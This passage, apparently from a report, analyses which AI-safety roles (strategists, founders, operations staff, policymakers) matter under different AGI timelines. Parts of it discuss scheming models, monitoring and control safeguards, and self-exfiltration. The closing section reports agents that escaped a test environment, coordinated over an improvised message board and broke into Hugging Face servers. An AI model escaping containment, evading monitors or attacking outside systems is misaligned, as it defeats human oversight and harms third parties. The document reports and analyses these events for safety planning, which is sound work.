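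Automation could cause the same shortage even if nobody cuts the intake on purpose. Juniors have traditionally developed research taste by running the experiments that employers now expect AI to run. They might learn faster by directing agents and seeing many more results, or they might approve work they don't understand and never learn to judge it. An organisation planning for 2035 therefore has reason to let juniors design and check some experiments themselves, even when an agent could finish sooner.

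## Strategists, founders and organisation builders

Strategists decide which problems matter most, in what order to tackle them, and who should work on each. For example, they might decide whether the next 50 recruits should test models for deception, protect them from theft or study how an AI-assisted coup could happen. Connectors make similar choices within technical research, while strategists also compare technical research with law, diplomacy and other kinds of work. The field then needs founders and managers who can build organisations to act on the strategists' conclusions.

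### Disentanglement research

In *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (2017), Carrick Flynn made an early and influential case that a shortage of strategists was holding the field back. Flynn handled recruitment at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and managed its AI strategy programme, so he met many able people whom the field could not use. He blamed this on a lack of "disentanglement research", his loose term for work in an area where the main concepts, questions and methods are still undefined.

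Ben Garfinkel, who commented on a draft, gave the example that AI might either improve steadily, as industrial technology did during the industrial revolution, or leap from roughly its present abilities to superhuman ones. With a clear list of such scenarios, people could say that a policy would help in two of them and fail in a third. Forethought later did similar work, comparing 2027, 2035 and 2045.

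Flynn thought disentangling would produce questions ordinary researchers could study, their answers would suggest a strategic direction, and policy work could then begin in earnest. Until then, most people would have to wait. Nobody knew, for instance, whether governments should set up national AI laboratories or make developers strictly liable for accidents. A mistaken law might be hard to reverse, because a group that has just won one law can hardly lobby for its opposite. Flynn considered only three or four recommendations safe enough to make, including funding safety research and avoiding arms races.

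On this account, one more disentangler would be very valuable, because they would create work for "dozens or hundreds" of others. But it would be hard to get one by spending money. Flynn, who had tried such research and failed, thought the aptitude was rare and only weakly related to other talents. The only good predictor he knew was having already done such research well, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom had. He advised people to try disentangling an unclear question and, if they didn't succeed, to build up skills and influence, because there might be only a "very narrow window" in which the field had to mobilise large numbers of people.

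Some reviewers of Flynn's draft doubted that disentanglement was so central, and disagreed with him about how many well-defined questions were ready to be answered. One reader of the published post warned that other groups, with less concern for rigour or human welfare, would offer policies in the meantime and gain influence. Another thought Flynn's method was wrong for governments and companies, because outsiders cannot understand them by theorising. This reader argued that if ten clever people theorised about the medical establishment, an experienced insider could refute their ideas in minutes. Flynn had partly allowed for this, since he also wanted people with high-level experience in policy, diplomacy and defence to work on strategy.

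The post is now headed "No longer endorsed", and policy work began before the questions became clear. *Advanced AI governance* (2023), a literature review, describes a community that already proposes concrete policies, although its research programmes remain unclear to both insiders and outsiders. Flynn therefore seems to have overstated how strictly one stage had to follow another. He may still have been right about the danger, since a field can produce many proposals while neglecting the most important problem.

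### A varied field before the problems are known

Flynn wanted a few rare people to find a direction before most others started work. Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, wanted to assemble a varied group early, because nobody could know which problems it would face. Allan Dafoe founded the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and, according to its profile of him, is now Director of Frontier Safety and Governance at Google DeepMind.

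Dafoe argues that if a superintelligent system may soon emerge from rapid self-improvement, it makes sense to concentrate on the groups most likely to build it. But AI might change the world as the combustion engine did, through many separate decisions. It is hard to name one person or group who could have prevented the urban sprawl or strategic bombers that resulted. Reducing such dangers takes people who understand markets, armies and governments as well as AI. Dafoe wanted the field to become a "Metropolis" with dense links to computer science, social science and policymaking, and feared it would remain an isolated "Island".

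Dafoe also thought funders misjudged what research is for. They tend to pay for written answers, which is reasonable in vaccine research but much less so in AI governance. He guessed that about 80% of the value of governance research came instead from the researchers' growing competence, reputation and contacts, and from the junior people they train and place in jobs. These become useful when a chief executive, general or head of state has to make an important decision and needs advisers. He still recommended aiming for good written research, because that is largely how people gain these other benefits.

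Dafoe's main example is nuclear weapons. In 1913 H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs, and his work helped the physicist Leo Szilard see the need for international control. But the negotiations of 1945 and 1946 depended on disputes over Eastern Europe, espionage and the beliefs of a few officials, none of which Wells could have planned for. Dafoe concludes that any plan for controlling AI written many years ahead will almost certainly fail, but that trying to write one prepares people to make a better plan when it is needed.

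The 80% figure is Dafoe's own estimate, and he had founded an institute to build this field. The nuclear example supports the more modest claim that negotiators need experts who can adapt. It doesn't show whether research posts produce such experts better than government jobs do.

Dafoe's figure also depends on people having time to develop. Suppose a research project is worth 100 units, with 20 from its written answers and 80 from the people it trains and makes known. If AI arrives when those people have delivered only a quarter of their value, the project is worth 40 units and the answers account for half. A funder planning for 2027 should therefore give much more weight to a project's findings than a funder planning for 2045.

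### How a near date changes the value of direction

Short AI timelines make strategists more valuable for setting the field's direction, because there may be no time to correct a bad choice. But new strategic research becomes less valuable, because its conclusions may come when the work is nearly over.

Suppose the field is working on the wrong problem and would take four years to notice the mistake without help. A strategist could find it sooner, and everyone would then change direction immediately. The table shows the share of the field's remaining work, counted from the end of 2026, that she would improve.

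| Time the strategist needs | AI research automated by end of 2027 | End of 2030 | End of 2035 | End of 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 75% | 94% | 42% | 20% |
| One year | 0% | 75% | 33% | 16% |
| Three years | 0% | 25% | 11% | 5% |

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one strategist needs three months to find a mistake in the field's plans and another needs a year. The first improves a much larger share of the remaining work if advanced AI arrives in 2027 than if it arrives in 2035. The second is too slow to help if it arrives in 2027, and is most useful if it arrives around 2030, because she then has just enough time and the field would otherwise find the mistake too late. The example suggests why short timelines can make strategy more valuable when it comes from a person who already has a well-informed view, but not when it comes from a new research institute.

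The result also depends on whether anyone else would notice the mistake. If nobody ever would, the strategist who needs a year improves 89% of the work done by 2035 and 95% of the work done by 2045. The hard-to-reverse bad laws that Flynn worries about are closer to this case. Strategists therefore still matter under long timelines, because some mistakes do serious harm only when they continue for many years.

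### Plans for 2027 and questions for 2045

*What's the short timeline plan?* (2025) is an example of strategy work under short timelines. Marius Hobbhahn, who works at Apollo Research, wrote a plan for an imagined AI company that fully expects to build AGI by 2027 and has promised to follow the plan if it causes no more than three months' delay. He thought existing public plans were too thin for such high stakes. He kept his own deliberately rough and meant it to prompt others to write better ones.

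Hobbhahn assumed that nobody would make a major breakthrough in safety research, that governments would change little, and that AGI would resemble current models. He argued that, at a minimum, the company had to prevent anyone from stealing its models and the models from copying themselves out. It also had to ensure that the first AI to greatly speed up safety research was not successfully scheming, which means secretly working against the people in charge of it.

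The plan relies on improved versions of tools that already existed, and its strategy is mostly in how it ranks and combines them. Current models do much of their reasoning in text that people can read. If that text remains readable and accurately reflects why a model acts as it does, Hobbhahn would rely mainly on monitoring it, and secondarily on "control", meaning safeguards designed to work even against a model that is trying to defeat them. If the reasoning becomes unreadable, he would put control first and monitoring second. To keep the reasoning readable, he would accept twice the cost in ordinary use and up to five times the cost where the stakes are high.

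Security work has to start early because some measures take years to develop and do not seem urgent until they are needed. Hobbhahn thought a company could probably not adopt the strictest recommended protections within two or three years, so it would have to choose among them. Only about a year remains before the end of 2027, so any measure that takes years and has not been started will not be ready for the shortest scenario.

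Hobbhahn wanted fundamental research to continue but gave it lower priority, because he thought it was too risky to work out the fundamentals first. He also wondered whether researchers should stop running many of their own experiments and instead write 100 project proposals for AI systems to carry out, though he had not thought this through. His suggestion is a more practical version of Nesov's idea that AI could take over unfinished research.

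The first reader to reply objected that Hobbhahn's plan left out governments. A plan centred on them would include demonstrations of dangerous capabilities, rehearsed explanations for senior policymakers, and proposals ready in case officials suddenly became alarmed. This disagreement affects whom to hire, because Hobbhahn's plan mostly needs engineers inside AI companies. Among the responses to his appeal, another writer found fairly complete plans for control and interpretability but none that led to an AI with goals people could trust, apparently because safety researchers found it easier to plan for their own specialities than for the whole problem.

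Hobbhahn's assumptions would be poor for 2035 and worse for 2045. He could assume that an American project would build AGI with a known type of neural network, but someone planning for 2045 has to ask who might build it, what it might be like, and whether the main danger will come from one system or from competition among many. These questions need new concepts, and a long timeline leaves time to develop them. It also eases Flynn's recruitment problem, because funders can let many people work on an unclear question and keep supporting the few who make progress.

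Some of this slower work could be useful even if AGI arrives soon. In a reply to *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, David Manheim argued that superintelligence might still be far away when an early form of AGI appears, and that making early systems safe would not necessarily make later ones safe.

### Founders, heads of operations and generalists

Even a correct strategy needs an organisation able to carry it out. In 2017, Flynn called the shortage of this capacity the field's second bottleneck. His institute alone had four operations posts to fill within months. One of his reviewers pointed out that the two bottlenecks were connected, because the field badly needed new institutions but nobody could know which ones to build before answering more of the basic questions.

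People in AI safety often call the staff who build and run organisations, such as operations managers, programme managers and chiefs of staff, "generalists", which is misleading because accountants and events managers are specialists. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* divides operations staff by how much they need to know about the field. Organisations can usually hire finance and legal staff from outside it. People who run fellowships have to judge which skills the field will need, so employers mostly look for them among people already involved in it.

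A head of operations can be worth several researchers for the same reason that a supervisor can. Suppose an organisation has money for six more researchers but nobody to recruit them, arrange their contracts and manage the larger budget. A good head of operations makes all six appointments possible, whereas adding a seventh researcher to the shortlist doesn't help. According to Zurek, a vacancy at this level can stop an organisation from growing.

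In *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers. It's generalists*, Topaz (2026) blames the shortage of generalists on a lack of training. Programmes train thousands of people a year for technical and policy research, but generalists have no comparable route. Ambitious junior people therefore apply for research fellowships even when they would be better at running things. The article announced the Generator Residency, a programme for generalists, so its claim of a shortage also served as an argument for that programme.

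Ryan Kidd of MATS makes a related argument in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), that the field gives more status to researchers and prolific writers than to people who start organisations, and that this drives would-be founders away. Kidd admits that he has less evidence than he would like and that, as a founder, he has a conflict of interest. Zurek adds that a company director usually gains pay and status for the extra responsibility, while the head of a safety organisation may gain neither compared with a technical researcher. Incubators, which help people start organisations, also tend to want founders with credibility, which people usually earn through research. This may exclude good managers who would never have made good researchers.

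One sceptical commenter on Kidd's post argued that the best safety organisations came from people who also wrote a lot and understood the problem well. They also noted that the most prominent founders connected with AI safety had started OpenAI, Anthropic and arguably DeepMind. If those companies made the world more dangerous, an extra founder could do more harm than good. Another commenter replied that few safety start-ups could do serious harm, apart from a new developer of advanced AI or an advocacy group that turned people against the cause. Either way, the number of new organisations is a poor measure of success.

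### Eight interviews about hiring

The most detailed recent evidence on generalists comes from a small team who were trying to move into generalist jobs themselves. In 2026 they approached about 20 organisations, heard from 12, and published their first findings based on eight interviews. The eight included one written reply and two conversations with the same person. Most participants worked in governance or field-building, and nearly all the technical organisations were still missing from the sample.

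Personal connections were the most reliable way into these jobs. Several employers said open recruitment brought few applications. This conflicts with Zurek's anecdotes of hundreds of applicants per post. Neither source gives counts, so the difference may reflect which organisations each covered. Employers also found written applications less informative now that AI can write them.

One participant, who matched candidates with employers, said about half the roles they handled in a year were related to operations. But a leader at a small, established research organisation did not consider hiring generalists a major problem, having filled the latest vacancy through a referral. The shortage may be severe for employers without good contacts even if well-connected employers hardly notice it.

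The interviewees also disagreed about what to look for in candidates. Some put commitment to reducing AI risk first, because they thought people could learn the rest. Others put professional skill first, reasoning that anyone willing to accept the field's pay and uncertain prospects had already shown some commitment. One organisation could therefore reject a candidate for lacking a quality that another hardly checks. The interviewers suspected that some managers mistake unfamiliarity with the field's vocabulary for a lack of concern about its aims.

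Hiring more people may not help much if the organisation loses their knowledge when they leave. One participant had joined a six-year-old organisation that had no record of how it had made past decisions, and had to trace them through former staff. Some of the apparent shortage of operations staff could therefore be a shortage of written procedures, which an organisation can begin to fix without recruiting.

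### Committed juniors and experienced outsiders

Zurek writes in her May 2026 review that employers hiring senior operations staff want people who are both experienced and committed to the mission, but mostly find committed juniors and experienced people without that commitment. She presents this as anecdotal. Several interview participants also described a shortage of people who had run things outside AI safety. These two accounts, along with those of Topaz and Kidd, come from a small circle. Zurek thanks Topaz and Kidd for comments on her review, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the accounts were independent.

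Nobody has collected systematic data showing that AI safety has too few leaders or founders. Leadership ranked first in Rethink Priorities' 2024 survey, but that covered all of effective altruism. Zurek thinks the field probably needs more leaders, but that it may have enough founders and too little support for them.

Other critics think experienced people exist but recruiters have not looked for them. Zurek had written that, apart from effective altruism's own organisers, there were almost no pools of experienced field-builders outside AI safety. When a reader questioned this, she replied that such people exist but are hard to find, because they share no professional community and their job titles vary. Another reader found the claim astounding and pointed to the environmental, labour, religious and voter registration movements, which employ tens of thousands of organisers. The Sierra Club,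 an American environmental group about 130 years old, has a chapter in every state. The reader added that these organisers have their own networks, many of them on LinkedIn. Someone who runs a career bootcamp was also surprised to hear of a shortage, because many participants were accomplished professionals interested in AI safety.

These objections convincingly criticise where employers search, but they do not establish that an organiser from another movement would do the job well, since few employers seem to have tried hiring one. There may also be a political reason to hire such organisers. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) suggests that a broader base may be the only way for the field to get what it wants, and experienced organisers know how to build one.

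People also disagree about how quickly an outsider can learn the field. Several interviewees thought a competent senior professional needed only weeks to learn enough for most generalist roles, and one described a hire with no background in AI safety who had become very effective in about that time. One reader, who had run a small safety organisation, doubted that this was possible without a lot of individual mentoring and thought hardly anyone provided it. This reader accepted that hiring an outsider as an accountant might work if they stayed in that role, but wanted anyone who might later set direction to understand the competing views of AI risk.

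Professional judgement, by contrast, takes years to develop, so the timeline affects which kind of candidate to prefer. An organisation preparing for the end of 2027 cannot turn a committed 23-year-old into a head of operations in time. It could instead hire an experienced charity manager and have a colleague spend the first weeks explaining the field. One interviewee with extensive hiring experience considered a background in charity management the best sign of a good operations hire. An organisation preparing for 2035 has nine years in which the 23-year-old could learn the job and the manager could decide whether the mission matters to them.

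## Policymakers and people with government experience

A charity can choose its own head of operations, but not who works for a government. Voters and presidents choose the people in charge, who recruit staff under rules about pay, nationality and security. Outsiders can add to a government's expertise, mostly by preparing candidates for government jobs.

### Officials, staff and outside experts

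AI policy depends on three groups of people. Officials with authority can sign an order, spend public money or propose a law. Staff who understand both AI and government can tell those officials what a test result means and which agency could act on it. Outside experts in universities, think tanks and companies can draft rules that the staff could apply.

Officials often know little about AI when they take charge of it. In October 2026 President Trump chose Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force" that coordinates federal AI policy. Clayton had previously run the Securities and Exchange Commission and served as a federal prosecutor, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). In Brussels, the European Commission gave its unit for the most advanced AI models to Matthieu Delescluse, who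 had spent years on telecoms policy and roaming charges. According to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, he has a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience of AI safety. Such appointments make sense if the job is mainly to get decisions through an institution, but they leave the official dependent on staff.

People with government experience seem to be the hardest staff to find. Governance employers MATS Research interviewed said candidates most lacked policy knowledge combined with direct experience of government. Many technically strong candidates did not know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch or how officials make regulations. Employers also wanted people who could explain a technical problem in a memo, build relationships with political opponents and accept partial wins. These findings rest on fewer interviews than the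 findings about technical roles.

Outside experts need some of the same knowledge. In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary scheme to test how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. If a model passes a classified threshold, the government asks for access to it up to 30 days before the developer releases it to selected partners. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the head of the National Security Agency both sets the threshold and decides which models pass it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. Liu wants government-funded research centres to check the tests. These centres already have defence contracts, secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI companies. Someone who understood only AI might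 have seen the problem but probably wouldn't have known that these centres could solve it.

### Why government experience takes years

Policy staff learn much of what they know by doing the job. MATS Research's interviewees gave political timing, relationships across party lines and the habits of a bureaucracy as examples. They thought trainees would learn far more in a congressional office, an agency or a think tank than from doing a policy project alone.

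A candidate may also need to live in Washington, London or Brussels, and many government posts are open only to citizens. This may be one reason leaders in Barnes's survey found it hard to hire Europeans who knew about AI. Some work also requires security clearance. For example, the threshold in Executive Order 14409 is classified, so a researcher without clearance cannot help set it. Even a candidate who meets these conditions may need ten years or more to become senior enough for ministers to ask their advice.

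Technical specialists can sometimes contribute much sooner. It takes much longer to learn to advise ministers on how to respond to technical findings. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes a team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) that attacks AI systems to find weaknesses in their safeguards. Its leader, Xander Davies, is a 25-year-old American who joined the institute after Harvard. He could start quickly because the institute already existed and was willing to hire a young foreigner.

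### Governance strategies before and after 2030

Siméon Campos's *AGI Timelines in Governance* (simeon_c, December 2022) compares what would work if AGI arrived before 2030 with what would work if it arrived later. Campos chose 2030 mainly because it was easy to remember. The table gives his main claims and his confidence in each.

| | AGI before 2030 | AGI after 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| What he expected | An organisation already trying to build AGI succeeds (85%) | Some governments are in the race (80%) |
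| | National policy has no strong positive effect (70%) | China is more likely to lead than before 2030 (85%) |
| What he favoured | Better governance inside AI companies (75%) | General community building (90%) |
| | Recruiting senior researchers and highly motivated young people (80%) | An AI safety community in China (80%) |
| | | Work with national governments (65%) |

The 75% for company governance is Campos's confidence that it is more promising before 2030 than after, not its chance of success. One reader said it would be more useful to know how much more promising each strategy was. Campos could be 90% sure that community building is more promising after 2030 even if the advantage were small.

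Campos used "strong" policy to mean something like forcing companies to cut their best models off from outside networks and confine them during training. He doubted that any national government would adopt one by 2030. Campaigners would first have to change public opinion, which he thought would probably take more than seven years in the United States. Companies looked easier to influence, because fewer than 15 of them were likely to build AGI and some of their staff were already worried. But he thought more than 50 companies might be competing by 2030, which would make approaching them one at a time less effective.

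Another reader doubted that the two approaches could be separated. This reader argued that activists rarely persuade companies to adopt expensive safeguards, but that companies do adopt them when a powerful state makes it a condition of doing business. If so, government expertise matters even to people who work only on company governance.

### The danger of betting on one date

Campos also argued that people who expect AGI soon should accept riskier plans. Suppose the field badly needs a new organisation and the only available founders are good but not ideal. A funder could wait for better founders if AGI were 15 years away, but Campos thought the funder should probably go ahead if it were only five years away.

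A reader called alexrjl objected that nobody should have "a timeline" in this sense, because the date of AGI is too uncertain. If two people's median dates differ by two years, their probabilities for AGI by any given year may differ by only a few percentage points. The reader was "extremely worried" by risky plans that look good only to someone sure AGI is close, since they may do more harm if it comes later than good if it comes soon.

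Although Campos expected AGI fairly soon, he agreed that the movement as a whole should hedge, and he wanted funders to do so by, for instance, paying for safety work in China. But he thought individuals and most organisations could not realistically prepare for every date, and should aim to finish their part of the problem by a particular year. He also believed funders were too reluctant to support imperfect projects, although he conceded that taking more risks was not good advice for everyone.

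His reply works well for a new organisation, because if the organisation fails the main loss is money and a few people's time, but it works less well for lobbying. Suppose an aggressive campaign for a new law does 10 units of good if AGI comes before 2030, but otherwise does 5 units of harm by turning officials against the subject. Someone who puts the chance of AGI before 2030 at 40% expects a net gain of 1 unit, while someone who puts it at 30% expects a net loss of half a unit. Few people know the probability well enough to choose between 30% and 40%.

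### What governments had done by December 2026

Campos's forecast about national policy has held so far, with three years left. Congress has passed no law that regulates AI broadly. In September 2026, several AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that includes internal and external reviews of their work. In November, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the administration had still not said how it would check compliance. Executive Order 14409 is also voluntary, and neither measure comes close to Campos's definition of "strong".

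Illinois, New York and California have passed their own AI laws. These laws don't contradict a forecast about national governments, but they show that it left out a way for the US to get AI rules without Congress. New York's law does not take effect until January 2027, so it is too early to look for results.

The European Union's AI Act is the most serious challenge to the forecast. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand access to the most advanced models, order extra safeguards, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. Companies that refuse face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue. The EU is not a national government, though, and Campos told a reader in 2022 that the EU might well do something ambitious. He doubted that the United States would copy such a policy, or that the policy would do much about the worst risks from British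 and American companies.

The Commission started using its powers within a month, when its AI Office sent developers formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. In some, the office asked about security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. It sent others to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Mondaq describes these requests as a preliminary tool, which the office can follow with its own evaluation of a model. The requests show that enforcement has begun, but they are not evidence that any model has become safer.

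The United States and China also agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI. The dialogue lets the two governments discuss incidents and rules but does not commit either to a particular safeguard.

Campos's reasons have held up less well than his forecast. He expected public concern to build slowly, but less than four years later AP was reporting growing anxiety about AI agents that had escaped their developers' control. Another reader had warned him in 2022 that incidents could change policy rapidly. Campos replied that he had hesitated over his figure for this reason, but thought it already left a fairly large (30%) chance of strong effects. In a separate exchange about regulation, he said that when many voters care about an issue, governments tend to do the least that will satisfy them. That describes the American response fairly well. His advice to avoid publicising AGI risk to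 the general public (60%) no longer applies, since he meant it only for a time when governments knew little about AGI.

Companies can still act faster than governments in at least some cases. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive said the company would delay the next stage of developing its latest model by six weeks to improve its safety, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. A short delay by one company falls far short of what Campos meant by a strong measure, and nobody outside Anthropic can yet tell what it achieved.

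### Slow laws and fast officials

The AI Act shows how long a law can take. A draft contained duties for general-purpose models in December 2022. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but the Commission could enforce those duties only from August 2026. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that the rules for most high-risk uses of AI start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products in August 2028. If AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, the December rules will have applied for about four weeks by then.

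Officials already in post can act much faster when something goes wrong. In late November 2026 a cyberattack forced Britain's work and pensions ministry to take services offline. On 28 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind about the pace of AI progress. In a letter to him dated 29 November, which the government published the next day, the AI Security Institute (2026) warned that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and may not be adequate for much more capable systems (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

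By 30 November, Burnham had told a parliamentary committee that he would chair a new cabinet committee on AI. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he also promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and offered other countries the institute's expertise. Nobody could have recruited and trained the institute's staff in those few days, but Britain had set it up in 2023, before most ministers had a pressing need for it.

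A rough calculation shows whom this favours, depending on when AI research is fully automated. Suppose an incident gives well-placed officials a real chance to change policy once every two years. An experienced official is already in a useful post and will retire in ten years, while a new recruit needs four years to reach a similar post. The table shows how many chances each can expect between the end of 2026 and full automation.

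| AI research automated by the end of | Experienced official | New recruit |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2035 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| 2045 | 5 | 7.5 |

More frequent incidents would raise every figure by the same proportion, so the comparison would not change. The experienced official is worth more in the first two scenarios, and the recruit is worth more in the third. A funder can rarely create experienced officials, but it can offer existing ones good briefings and draft rules they could use at short notice. This is worth doing now even if the next incident is two years away.

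The calculation assumes that people keep their posts, which is a poor assumption in the United States. David Sacks, whom Trump named as his first AI czar in December 2024, stepped down in 2026. The federal agency that tests AI models hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. A policy expert who spends four years working towards one particular job may find that it is gone, so it is safer to build skills that several agencies could use.

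### Staff at the British, American and European agencies

The agencies that would use this expertise are small. Britain's AISI has roughly 100 employees from universities, technology companies and British intelligence, according to The New York Times. Mint's *AI oversight* puts its budget at about £66 million a year. The American agency, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), gets $10 million, about an eighth as much. If each employee cost $250,000 a year including equipment, its budget would pay for 40 people.

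News reports give slightly different sizes for the European team, partly because they count it at different times. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gives 36 for the unit that evaluates the most advanced models, and tportal gives 37. AsiaOne's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* describes 38 people as an expansion of the AI Office, probably referring to the same team. The whole office has about 145 staff, according to a Commission official cited in Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*.

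| Agency | People | Powers over advanced models |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | About 100 | Tests them by agreement with developers |
| US CAISSI | No headcount published by AP, which calls it tiny | Tests them under voluntary arrangements |
| EU AI Office | About 145, with 35 to 38 on the most advanced models | Can demand access, order changes and fine companies |

Each agency seems to lack something different. The European unit has the strongest powers but too few people to use them widely. Dagens PS cites an estimate that the work will probably need more than 150 people, and reports that hiring is slow because the EU, with its rigid pay scales, cannot compete with AI companies. Eight think tanks have asked for 160 staff by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). Reaching that number in four years would require a net increase of about 30 people a year. Donors cannot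 change the pay scales, but they can train eligible Europeans and help them apply. The unit also had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, while it was preparing for enforcement.

AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported on 24 October that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) would get an additional £120 million. That month the institute listed eight openings. At least four only invited expressions of interest, including one for a research director, and three others were for senior engineers or team leads. This suggests that the institute wants experienced people more than beginners, though a list of vacancies does not show how hard they are to fill. The institute also has direct access to ministers. In September the government made Jade Leung both the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to its AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's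 *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

The American agency is short of experts and money, has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported in October that the administration planned to move three of the agency's senior officials to the White House. AP found critics who feared politics would influence the agency's findings, and others who thought closer contact with the president might bring it attention and money. Extra researchers would achieve little if nobody with authority wanted their results. For now, someone who could persuade Congress to give the agency secure funding and a duty to publish might help more than another tester.

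### Which countries matter at which dates

Delaney thinks American policy matters on nearly all timelines, while policy in China and in "middle powers" such as Britain, France and Canada matters more on medium and long ones. The case for the United States is strong because the leading developers are American. Five American companies also control about 70% of the world's AI computing power, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). If transformative AI arrives in 2027, no other government will have comparable control over the people who build it.

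Delaney's rule fits middle powers less well. In April 2026 AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos model, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. So a middle power can produce useful evidence even on the shortest timeline if a company gives it access. The EU can now demand access by law, which makes an extra expert in Brussels more valuable on short timelines than Delaney's rule implies.

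Agreements between countries take longer. Finland and Norway have proposed an international body to monitor AI safety, with support from 20 other countries and the EU, but *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the US government opposes international regulation. Burnham hopes to get a G20 agreement on AI in November 2027, weeks before the shortest scenario ends, and has admitted that the world cannot wait until the summit to act. In 2022, Campos was 80% confident that people should be more wary of relying on large coalitions if AGI comes before 2030. He added that anyone whose plan depended on a large coalition should start building it immediately, so that the plan could begin within a few years.

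The case for long-term investment is clearest for safety work in China. In 2022 Campos estimated a 35% chance that China would catch up with Western AI by 2035. He thought that Chinese developers cared little about safety and that the existing safety community had hardly any influence there. China has since set up an institute broadly similar to Britain's, according to The New York Times, so a newcomer would have something to build on. Campos recommended building ties with Chinese researchers, taking advice from people who know the country, and never presenting safety as a contest between the United States and China. He feared that Chinese developers might otherwise see safety as something that domineering Americans wanted to impose on them.

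Such work mostly needs Chinese researchers and officials, whom Western funders cannot appoint, and Mandarin speakers, whom AI safety organisations already struggle to hire. If building a community with some influence takes eight years, it would have to begin by 2027 to be ready for the 2035 scenario. The few people who already understand AI and both governments can help much sooner, because the dialogue agreed in September needs advisers now.

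## Relationships with the leading AI developers

Most outsiders, including the British and American testing agencies, can examine an AI company's unreleased systems only if the company agrees. A working relationship with a leading developer is therefore a resource, and a team that has one can learn and change far more than a team with the same skills and money that doesn't.

METR needed Anthropic's internal data to estimate how fast the company was improving its AI. Relationships also help outsiders get their findings used. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company's account of a cyberattack by its AI agents in July 2026, drew partly on an assessment by METR and the safety research group Redwood Research. Through these relationships, a warning can also reach someone with the authority to stop a dangerous experiment.

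Outsiders and safety researchers can have four kinds of relationship with a developer:

- Employment gives the most detailed knowledge and some say in daily decisions. The company can also dismiss an employee and control what they publish.
- In a research collaboration, a company and an outside group study a question together. For example, Apollo Research and OpenAI tested training methods meant to stop models from scheming. Both sides have to want the question answered.
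- Formal access is a written agreement about what evaluators may see, whom they may talk to and what they may publish.
- Personal trust leads someone inside to answer a question candidly or mention a problem that nobody has asked about.

### Why a near date favours these relationships

The case for building relationships with the leading AI developers is strongest if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027. Today's leading companies, where safety researchers already work, would then probably build transformative AI, and nobody would have time to create a new institution with similar access. On longer timelines, other developers may take the lead. Ord suggests in his essay for Forethought that an investment bubble might burst and eliminate the companies that moved first.

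Outsiders could lose access to the leading AI developers if the lead moved to China, as METR's past work shows. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 rounds of model evaluations since March 2023. Twelve were partnerships, all with OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, and neither company took part. METR could test those models after their release but could not watch them being trained or see how their developers used them internally.

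The second premise, that safety researchers already have influence inside the companies, is harder to confirm. In July 2026 more than 1,100 AI company employees signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. McAleese had counted about that many people in the whole AI safety field a year earlier, so concern about the pace of development probably extends well beyond the safety teams. But the number of signatures doesn't show how much influence the signatories have. The companies made their main commitments on outside evaluation in September, after the July attack became public. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), researchers had also left Anthropic and spoken publicly about the danger before its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. It is impossible to tell how much the letter contributed.

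Events inside OpenAI suggest that staff can see a problem and still fail to stop it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, an internal team realised in late May that some models had found a way out of their test environment and could get online. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised another alert, about agents using an improvised message board to move around the network. The staff on call let the test continue. In July the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and ran code on 41 of its production servers.

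Giving outsiders more access might not have changed that decision, because people with access already had the warning. An outsider who recognised how serious the alert was and could reach a senior manager might have helped. OpenAI accepts, with hindsight, that some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

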